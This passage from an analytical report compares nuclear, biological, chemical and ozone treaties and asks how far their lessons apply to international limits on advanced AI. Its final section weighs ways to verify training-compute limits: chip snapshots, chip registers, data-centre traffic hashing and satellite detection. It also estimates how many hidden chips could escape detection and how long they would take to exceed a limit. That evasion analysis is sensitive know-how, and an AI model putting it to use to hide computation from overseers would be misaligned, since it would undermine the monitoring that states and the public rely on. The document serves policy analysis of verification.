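Moscow comes closest to demanding equality with the United States, since the limits Putin offered to keep were the same for both countries. Beijing officially asks for American and Russian cuts, and Shen has said that China will not enter an arms race with anyone. An unsigned Hindustan Times article, *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up*, argues that China will not negotiate until it reaches parity, but this is the article's judgement, not a Chinese statement.

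Neither Rubio nor DiNanno asks in these statements for as many weapons as both rivals combined. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress said American forces must account for combined aggression by Russia and China, but it did not say how many weapons that would take. The same year Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States did not need to outnumber the two together. Deterring two countries requires enough weapons that would survive an attack to retaliate against both, which may be far fewer than their combined total.

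Milder demands can be compatible. If Russia and China each accepted half the American number, the United States could have 1,500 and they could have 750 each. All three could also accept 1,000, if American leaders were willing to be outnumbered two to one in a war against both Russia and China.

Britain and France, which have 515 warheads in their stockpiles, make it harder to agree on limits. If Russia wanted to match the three Western arsenals combined and the United States wanted to match Russia, no numbers would satisfy both unless Britain and France disarmed. A shared Western ceiling would solve this, but the United States would have to accept fewer warheads than Russia. Under a ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, the 400 that Britain and France deploy would leave the United States 1,150. Russian officials may be seeking something less strict, since Britain and France could take part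 in talks without having their warheads counted toward an American total.

The Chinese request that Trump described has a similar three-way problem. A cut of 2,000 would reduce the American stockpile from 3,700 to 1,700. That would still be nearly three times China's 620, but far below Russia's 4,400, so Washington would probably want Russia to cut too. If the 1,342 American warheads already retired counted towards the 2,000, the stockpile would have to shrink by only 658. Trump's remark does not make clear which kind of weapon he meant, and negotiators would need to establish that first.

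### China's growing arsenal

China had about 250 warheads in 2015 and has about 600 today, according to *What comes after New START?* from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. Rubio puts the number in the "low 200s" in 2020, which makes the growth look faster. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. According to the Hindustan Times article, China's first target is about 1,780, roughly what the United States and Russia each deploy, and the Pentagon expects China to reach it around 2035.

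Other evidence suggests a large expansion. The same article reports that China had 20 missile silos in 2020 and is heading for at least 350, and that its uranium enrichment has risen by half since the start of 2025. But the pace is uncertain. SIPRI estimated that China was adding about 100 warheads a year from 2023, while its latest figures show China, India and North Korea adding only 40 between them during 2025. China would have to add 95 a year to grow from 620 warheads in January 2026 to 1,000 in January 2030, and it has not said at what number it will stop.

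China has a reason to wait because its arsenal is growing. A freeze today would hold it at 620 warheads, and in a few years it may be able to negotiate with 1,000. In the earlier example of shifting power, the rising state accepted a cap because its rival would otherwise attack. Attacking a nuclear-armed China would be far too dangerous for the United States to make that threat credible, so China risks less by delaying talks than the rising state in the example did.

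The United States does have another form of pressure. DiNanno said it could deploy more warheads from storage. It has about 1,930 there, three times China's whole stockpile, and loading some of them onto existing missiles should be quicker than building new weapons. That might make a limit more attractive to Beijing, or convince it that 1,000 warheads will not be enough. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia might respond by loading extra warheads faster than the United States.

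DiNanno argues that China used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its nuclear arsenal. This is a fair objection to another long treaty with Russia alone, but a weaker one to Putin's offer of one extra year. Even if China had added 100 warheads a year, it would have had only about 720 when that year ended.

### Missile defence

Trump plans a missile defence system with interceptors on the ground and in space. In a joint declaration in May 2026, Xi and Putin said the system threatened global strategic stability, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). DiNanno's terms include no limits on missile defence.

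As in the Reykjavik example, a small arsenal is more sensitive to missile defense. If a tenth of China's 620 warheads survived an American first strike, China could retaliate with 62. If interceptors stopped half of those, China would need an arsenal of 1,240 for 62 to get through. Chinese planners could regard that increase as only maintaining their ability to retaliate, while American planners saw an arsenal twice the size.

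The interceptor plan cannot have started the build-up, because China's new silo fields became public in 2021, before Trump returned to office. Older American defences, or the fear of better ones, may have contributed. The Hindustan Times article offers a less defensive motive, deterring the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. Either motive could explain the silos, but a treaty limiting interceptors would address only China's fear of losing its ability to retaliate.

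### Monitoring

The American terms would need much closer monitoring than New START did, because inspectors would have to enter the storage bunkers that earlier treaties did not cover. China has never accepted inspections like those under New START, and a state with fewer weapons has more to lose if a rival learns where they are.

The dispute over nuclear testing shows how little the governments agree about verification. The United States accuses China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denies. CNN reported in October that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites and that Beijing had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Two days after the CNN report, Yeaw argued in a presentation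 at the UN that the test-ban treaty's monitoring system could not verify a complete ban. Several diplomats found his manner confrontational.

Some limits would need less intrusive verification. Lewis, cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it filled all its launchers. China could therefore promise to respect that limit without giving up much. The Council warns that this arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. It also suggests a three-way agreement to announce missile tests in advance, as China did voluntarily before firing missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

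It is hard to say how much the difficulty of monitoring has delayed a new treaty, because the governments have not got as far as designing inspections. They might be avoiding that step because they expect it to fail, which is Fearon's selection effect. But the United States let Putin's offer lapse mainly because the offer left out China and short-range weapons, and better inspections would not have resolved either objection.

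### Missing diplomacy or different goals

Kimball blames a lack of serious diplomacy, above all in Washington. He says that Trump and Putin were due to discuss arms control in Alaska in August 2025 but ended the meeting before reaching it, and that Washington then left Putin's offer unanswered and did not try to negotiate a successor before the treaty expired. Kimball proposes in the Arms Control Association's journal that all P5 states freeze their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia return to sustained talks.

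His case is stronger for Russia than for China. A freeze would leave China with a sixth of the American stockpile, which is close to what it has refused since Trump first proposed three-way talks in 2019. American and Chinese officials met in November 2023, under Biden, but China broke off those contacts in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Trump has since called a pending sale "a very good negotiating chip", so Taiwan may now be part of the negotiations.

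In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg thinks that better diplomacy would make little difference. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, says the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while Russia and China want to overturn it. In his view, Russia and China are building up their arsenals to serve that aim, so they will not accept meaningful limits. He favours talking to both governments but warns against turning the talks into negotiations. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when states need it least.

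Trachtenberg is probably right that the three governments mean different things by stability. But a treaty requires each government to prefer it to having no treaty, not to agree with the others about the world order. The Soviet Union also wanted a different world order, and it still destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty. Trachtenberg replies that Moscow used treaties to seek advantage and often cheated. Russia's later conduct under the INF Treaty supports him on cheating, but American officials also sought advantage in the ABM Treaty, and both sides signed it.

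He also wrote, in June 2025, that Moscow had no interest in "mutual restraint". Putin's offer three months later is weak evidence against that claim, because it included no inspections and would have limited American forces as well as Russian ones. Russia could have made the same offer if it wanted only to gain time. Washington could have tested the offer without giving up much by accepting on condition that inspections resumed.

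Washington could test China in a similar way with a written proposal that gave Beijing some of what it asks for, such as a first cut in the American stockpile and a limit on interceptors, in return for a verified halt to Chinese construction. If Kimball is right, China should eventually answer with numbers of its own, whereas if Trachtenberg is right, it should refuse every version or raise its demands whenever Washington met them. One refusal would prove little, since a government holding out for better terms also refuses early offers. If Xi really gave the figure of 2,000, that would count against Trachtenberg, because a government that will not accept any limits has no need to state its terms.

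The record so far most clearly supports a dispute over terms as the reason no treaty has replaced New START. China's growth has made Beijing less hurried to reach an agreement and Washington less willing to settle with Moscow alone. Russia and the United States already had workable limits, and Russia had offered to keep them. The American government insisted that China take part, which made an agreement with Russia depend on a harder one that included China.

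## When have rivals accepted binding global rules?

The United States, Russia and China cannot agree on new limits for their nuclear forces, but all three belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Nearly every other state belongs to them too. The treaties differ in how much military advantage members gave up, whether members could see cheating without intrusive inspections, who paid and who received compensation, and how members punished violations.

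### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a weapon before 1967. These are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5). All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every member to pursue disarmament.

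Members without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards. Each tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to track the material between visits. They aim to notice quickly if enough goes missing for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At first inspectors concentrated on declared material, so Iraq could hide much of its programme elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that opens more sites to inspectors, but members can decline to sign it.

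The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept these safeguards. Inspectors mostly visit civilian plants in countries with no nuclear forces for an enemy to target, so the transparency–security trade-off is milder than it would be in Russia or China. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up very little, mainly the freedom to hand nuclear weapons to their allies. The other members gave up more, but many of them had an ally's protection or preferred a region without nuclear weapons.

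If the IAEA's board finds that a member has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty (*'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears*, The Korea Herald).

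Some governments back down after being caught breaking the rules. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that they do so more readily if they can deny ever having broken them, because they then avoid a political penalty at home. Nuclear technology makes denial easier because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A government that shuts an enrichment plant can say it only ever wanted to generate electricity.

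### Superpower collusion

Scholars have described the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty both as a grand bargain that benefits everyone and as a cartel of nuclear states that keeps others out. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman combine the two views. They argue that the superpowers had to work together to coerce some states into compliance, but that this was practical only if most states complied voluntarily.

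Suppose that 30 states could build a bomb, and that stopping one that won't abstain by choice takes 3 units of the superpowers' resources. If the superpowers will commit 12 units in total, they can stop four states. That is enough if the other 26 abstain by choice. If only 20 do, six states will build a bomb, and their neighbours will have less reason to go on abstaining.

Each superpower also had to worry that the other would let its own allies acquire nuclear weapons. By cooperating, the superpowers shared the burden of enforcement and reduced this risk. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' willingness to cooperate to the trouble that earlier nuclear programmes had caused inside their alliances. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China tested one in 1964, after breaking with Moscow.

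The historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb, as Maddux and Macdonald (2017) report in *Article Review Forum 68*. He also thinks that once the superpowers were equally vulnerable to each other, they had to accept and stabilise the existing order in Europe. His explanation changes the motive but not the main point that the two rivals agreed on the treaty because it mostly restricted other countries.

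Coe and Vaynman tested their theory using data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect. More than 30 states have explored getting the bomb, but only nine have it. The treaty cannot account for the whole difference, because a state that has already decided against nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing.

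### The disarmament promise and the 2026 review

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them, but its opinion was not binding.

The non-nuclear states once had some leverage, because the treaty was due to run for only 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for promises, including a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The 2000 review conference then adopted 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and the 2010 conference adopted a 64-point action plan, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026). By then the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear states ignored these plans.

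No NPT review conference since 2010 has reached consensus. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupies. The 2026 conference also ended without an agreed document, on 22 May. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

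Every non-nuclear member already has that obligation, so the sentence added nothing to Iran's duties, and Iran denies wanting the bomb. But the sentence named only Iran, which may have feared that accepting it would look like a confession. Pauly's argument would predict this sort of difficulty. Iran also objected because the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence about Iran. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the document to a decision.

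Agreement on Iran would not have produced much disarmament. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the P5 argued about each other's arsenals but worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations recorded that the last version no longer mentioned a successor to New START, no-first-use policies or a halt to producing fissile material. It called for "constructive dialogue". The United States also tried to delete a call for the nuclear states to ratify the test-ban treaty, but most members succeeded in keeping it.

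The P5's joint editing fits the cartel view of the treaty fairly well, though each of the five also had its own reasons to dislike the deleted passages. Viet said delegations shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but differed on how to reach it. Members remain legally bound by the treaty despite the failure and will hold the next review in 2031.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

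Frustration with Article VI led other states to write their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not let another state deploy nuclear weapons on their territory, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty requires help for people harmed by nuclear tests or attacks.

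The nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, and nearly all the parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the older Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Supporters hope that the ban will gradually make the weapons less legitimate. South Africa, which presided over the review conference, built a small arsenal under apartheid and later destroyed it. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that global tensions make abolition more urgent and do not justify delay, as Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) reports. Governments that rely on deterrence draw the opposite conclusion from the same tensions. If they refuse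 limits out of fear, the treaty does not remove that fear, because it gives them no new way to check on a rival or protect themselves against one that cheats.

### A ban without inspectors

The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins for use as weapons. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The United States seemed to lose little by signing, because biological weapons acted slowly and unpredictably and it had nuclear weapons for deterrence. American officials also worried that poorer states might copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

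The convention did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its bioweapons programme, partly through an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

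Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly doing the same. If Soviet leaders believed this too, inspections in both countries might have weakened one motive for the programme and made it harder to hide. But the belief may equally have been an excuse for a programme they wanted anyway.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not make them more confident that other members were complying, and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The second objection is another example of the transparency–security trade-off, which in this case applied to drug companies' secrets as well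 as military ones.

The first objection has some merit because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Suppose a country has 5,000 laboratories and one of them works on weapons. If inspectors wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the others, they will have about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. Visits could still make a large programme harder to hide and deter it to some extent, but they would leave a rival unsure about most of the alarms.

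Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening it in 2022. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that any new measures must also cover attacks on agriculture and materiel and the risks that AI adds. A wider scope would give inspectors even more legitimate activity to distinguish from weapons work.

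### Chemical weapons and their inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, went much further. Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors from a new body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watched. The inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of them Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The American effort cost roughly $40 billion, and the United States and other countries helped pay for the Russian one.

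By the 1990s the weapons had become less useful to both countries because soldiers had masks and protective suits and both armies could rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Many of the shells were old and dangerous to store. Inspectors at a specially built destruction plant learned little about how either army would fight, and the managed-access rules described earlier protected secrets at more sensitive places. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a short-notice challenge inspection, which would have tested those rules.

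The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical companies supported ratification partly because they would otherwise have lost exports.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine after joining. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of one of the investigations. The United States bombed Syrian targets that year, and did so again in 2018 with Britain and France. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

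Britain also accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denied. Western governments expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions, but they were not going to bomb a state with nuclear weapons, so the threat that had forced Syria to join could not work against Russia.

### How the ozone treaty changed the incentives

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out substances that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. Every country benefits when one stops using CFCs, so each might prefer to let the others pay for the change.

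Barrett (1994) argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that environmental treaties must be self-enforcing because no third party can enforce them. This means that no country should gain by leaving or staying out, given what the others do.

Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* how the Montreal Protocol achieved this. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. From 1990, a Multilateral Fund financed by rich countries also covered developing countries' compliance costs. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

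An invented example shows how the trade ban and the payments work together. Suppose that phasing out CFCs costs a country 5 and that its own phase-out brings it a benefit of 1, so that staying out looks better by 4. Trade in the affected goods with the rest of the world is worth 10 to it. If a share s of the other countries have joined, a member can trade only with them and gets 10s, while a non-member gets 10(1 − s) from the rest. Joining is at least as good as staying out when

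1 − 5 + 10s ≥ 10(1 − s), or s ≥ 0.7.

A payment of 4 from the fund lowers the threshold to 0.5.

| Share of other countries that have joined | Gain from joining, no payment | Gain from joining, with payment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | −8 | −4 |
| 50% | −4 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 8 |

This is an assurance game, so staying out remains the better choice if few countries have joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise find that linking trade to a shared benefit creates, at best, a coordination game. The Montreal negotiators addressed this by delaying the treaty's entry into force until at least 11 members, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

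India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and planned to expand its use of CFCs. It joined in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and members promised payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

Barrett reports that members never had to impose the trade ban. The threat was credible because a ban would also have stopped production from moving to non-members, so the countries imposing it stood to gain. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped industrial countries' greenhouse-gas emissions. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 in the next period. But it also had to consent to its next cap, so it could demand one loose enough to cancel the penalty.

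By 2022 countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2022). The chemicals already in the air take decades to disappear. Their level over the Antarctic has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Under current policies, the ozone layer there should return to its 1980 condition by around 2066.

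Scientists can also detect large violations by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China tightened enforcement.

The treaty's designers had an easier problem than most. Barrett notes that ozone loss harmed every country, that substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and that the companies making CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. Some economists concluded that the treaty merely recorded cuts governments would have made anyway, but Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and found that the treaty had an effect.

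### Why trade bans work less well for weapons

Countries that used CFCs to make refrigerators also wanted to export the refrigerators, so the Montreal Protocol's ban on importing such products from non-members made staying out less attractive. This kind of ban works less well for missiles, because an army does not need foreign customers for them. Other governments can threaten to cut unrelated trade instead, but they would lose that trade too, and a large economy can retaliate.

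Weapons also become more useful to a holdout as others disarm. In the example, if every other country has joined, the last one gets 6 by joining, even without a payment, and nothing from trade by staying out. If being the only armed state were worth more than 6, it would stay out, and no level of membership would make joining worthwhile. Rich countries could offer it a larger payment, but the money might not make up for a risk to its survival, and it could spend the money on weapons.

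Nuclear suppliers have tried something like the Montreal trade ban. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, they formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or given up its bombs. The United States had pressed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner. Members of the Montreal Protocol would have protected their own industries by enforcing the trade ban, whereas the nuclear suppliers risked losing sales and a useful partner if they enforced their restriction.

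### Conditions that recur

| Treaty | Military advantage given up | Could members see cheating without intrusive inspections? | Payment and compensation | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Very little for the five nuclear states, possibly a lot for others | Partly: tests are visible, secret plants less so | Access to civilian nuclear technology, and protection for some allies | Security Council sanctions, subject to veto; pressure and air strikes outside the treaty |
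| Nuclear ban treaty | None, since no member has the weapons | Partly, as above | Help for victims and contaminated areas | No specified penalty |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little, in the American view | No | No compensation for giving up weapons | Complaint to the Security Council, subject to veto |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Little for states with nuclear weapons | Partly: large stockpiles are hard to hide, small ones easier | Members paid for their own destruction; other states helped Russia | Loss of voting rights and trade limits; sanctions and air strikes outside the treaty |
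| Montreal Protocol | None | Mostly, from trade data and air measurements | Rich countries paid developing ones | Threat of a trade ban |

Rivals have accepted binding global rules most often when the strongest members gave up little military advantage. The INF Treaty required them to give up more, but it bound only two main rivals and needed much closer inspections than most global treaties have. Giving up little advantage does not ensure compliance, however. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons on a large scale when other members had no inspectors and no reliable way to see inside its laboratories. The destruction of declared chemical weapons stockpiles went better, probably because inspectors could watch it without learning much that would help an enemy.

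Compensation mattered most when a state expected to lose by taking part, as India did under the Montreal Protocol, or could not easily afford to comply, as when Russia had to destroy its chemical stockpile. Reliable punishment of great powers is rare. All three weapons treaties that the P5 have joined leave the strongest measures to the Security Council, where each of the five can protect itself with its veto.

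These five treaties are too few to show how much each condition matters. Even if the four questions had only yes-or-no answers, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and five treaties could cover at most five of them. The treaties are also a biased sample, because negotiators completed all five. A fair comparison would include failures such as the biological protocol and the bans that governments considered privately but never proposed, and nobody has a complete list of those.

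## How far does the nuclear experience apply to artificial intelligence?

Rival states would probably give up more by limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) than they did by joining most global treaties, because governments expect AI to strengthen both their economies and their armed forces. Cheating could also be hard to detect, although that depends on what the agreement limits.

### Telling military from civilian use

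Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, yet states have managed to limit some of them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why states can limit some technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two look alike, rivals need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch a violation. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector can learn about matters unrelated to the agreement.

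| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with few or no inspections. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear materials | Almost no agreements. Examples: cyber weapons, drones |

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies this way, some of them in more than one period. They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

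Satellites moved into the dead zone as they improved. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons, so the two countries could agree to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans struggled to prove that it wasn't one. Talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

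Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too. A military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and governments will not want to show rivals code that they also use elsewhere. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on how they use AI instead of limiting what each may have. The drawback is that other states can respond only after a violation has done damage.

Their conclusion applies better to a ban on military AI than to a limit on all very large AI systems, military or civilian. The INF Treaty banned missiles by range, so inspectors did not have to determine whether a missile was nuclear or conventional. Under a size limit, they would likewise not have to determine an AI system's purpose. But the limit would also rule out valuable civilian systems, and inspectors would still have to enter data centres that serve many customers.

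### Checking what the chips computed

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early system for verifying limits on such runs:

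1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer must produce a transcript, and the two sides check that training as it describes would have led to those weights.
4. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

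The developer could hand over hashes, short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents, in place of the weights themselves.

A small sample of chips can be enough to detect a forbidden run. If a government uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for such a run, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. This works only if the snapshots are genuine and the inspectors know about all 100,000 chips.

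Researchers have not yet built a verification system that could withstand a determined government's attempts to evade it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. For now, they expect a state could get around the first three, partly because it might distrust the hardware or secretly alter it.

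There has been some progress since. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre and later requiring the operator to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The method could rule out undeclared work inside a known building, but not in a hidden one. Inspectors could already visit data centres, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing such checks on exported chips first.

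| Method | State in 2026 | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Available, and reliable for large sites | Where the large data centres are |
| Electricity records | Available if the host's power companies cooperate | Other heavy users of power, such as factories |
| Chip registers and factory tracking | Feasible, because few firms make the chips | How much compute a state has, and where |
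| On-site inspection | Feasible, but not continuous | Layout, security and possibly customers |
| Chip logs, network taps and power sensors | Need research | Little if they work as intended, but models and data if someone has tampered with them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Feasible, with uncertain results | Whatever the staff know and choose to tell |

The trade-off between transparency and security therefore looks severe today but might become milder. Hashing protects a model much as an information barrier protects a warhead's design, but it cannot hide where the data centre is. A register of where all the chips are would also give a rival a list of targets.

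### Chips that nobody has declared

Tracking new chips should be easier than tracking uranium, which many countries mine. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. In 2023, Shavit worried about hundreds of thousands of older chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Researchers using public sources had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but had matched only 15 per cent to particular buildings. The paper estimates that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing work.

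Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s (a common Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measure) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that would look odd on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are easier to hide. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

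Whether such sites matter depends on where the limit is set. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest limit. The table uses an assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100.

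| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 790 years |

A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to verify than one of 10²⁴, because breaking it would require a site that satellites should be able to find, while a site used to break the lower limit could look like an ordinary commercial building. As with nuclear weapons, the stricter limit needs closer monitoring. However, one secret run slightly above 10²⁴ would gain a state very little, because companies have already published models trained with four or five times as much computation. To get ahead, a state would have to cheat repeatedly or on a larger scale, which would give others more chances to notice.

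These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide their sites. If a government did so, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

### A limit that weakens every year

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, so a model that once took 10,000 chips would take about 123. Satellites that could have found the original cluster could not find one that small.

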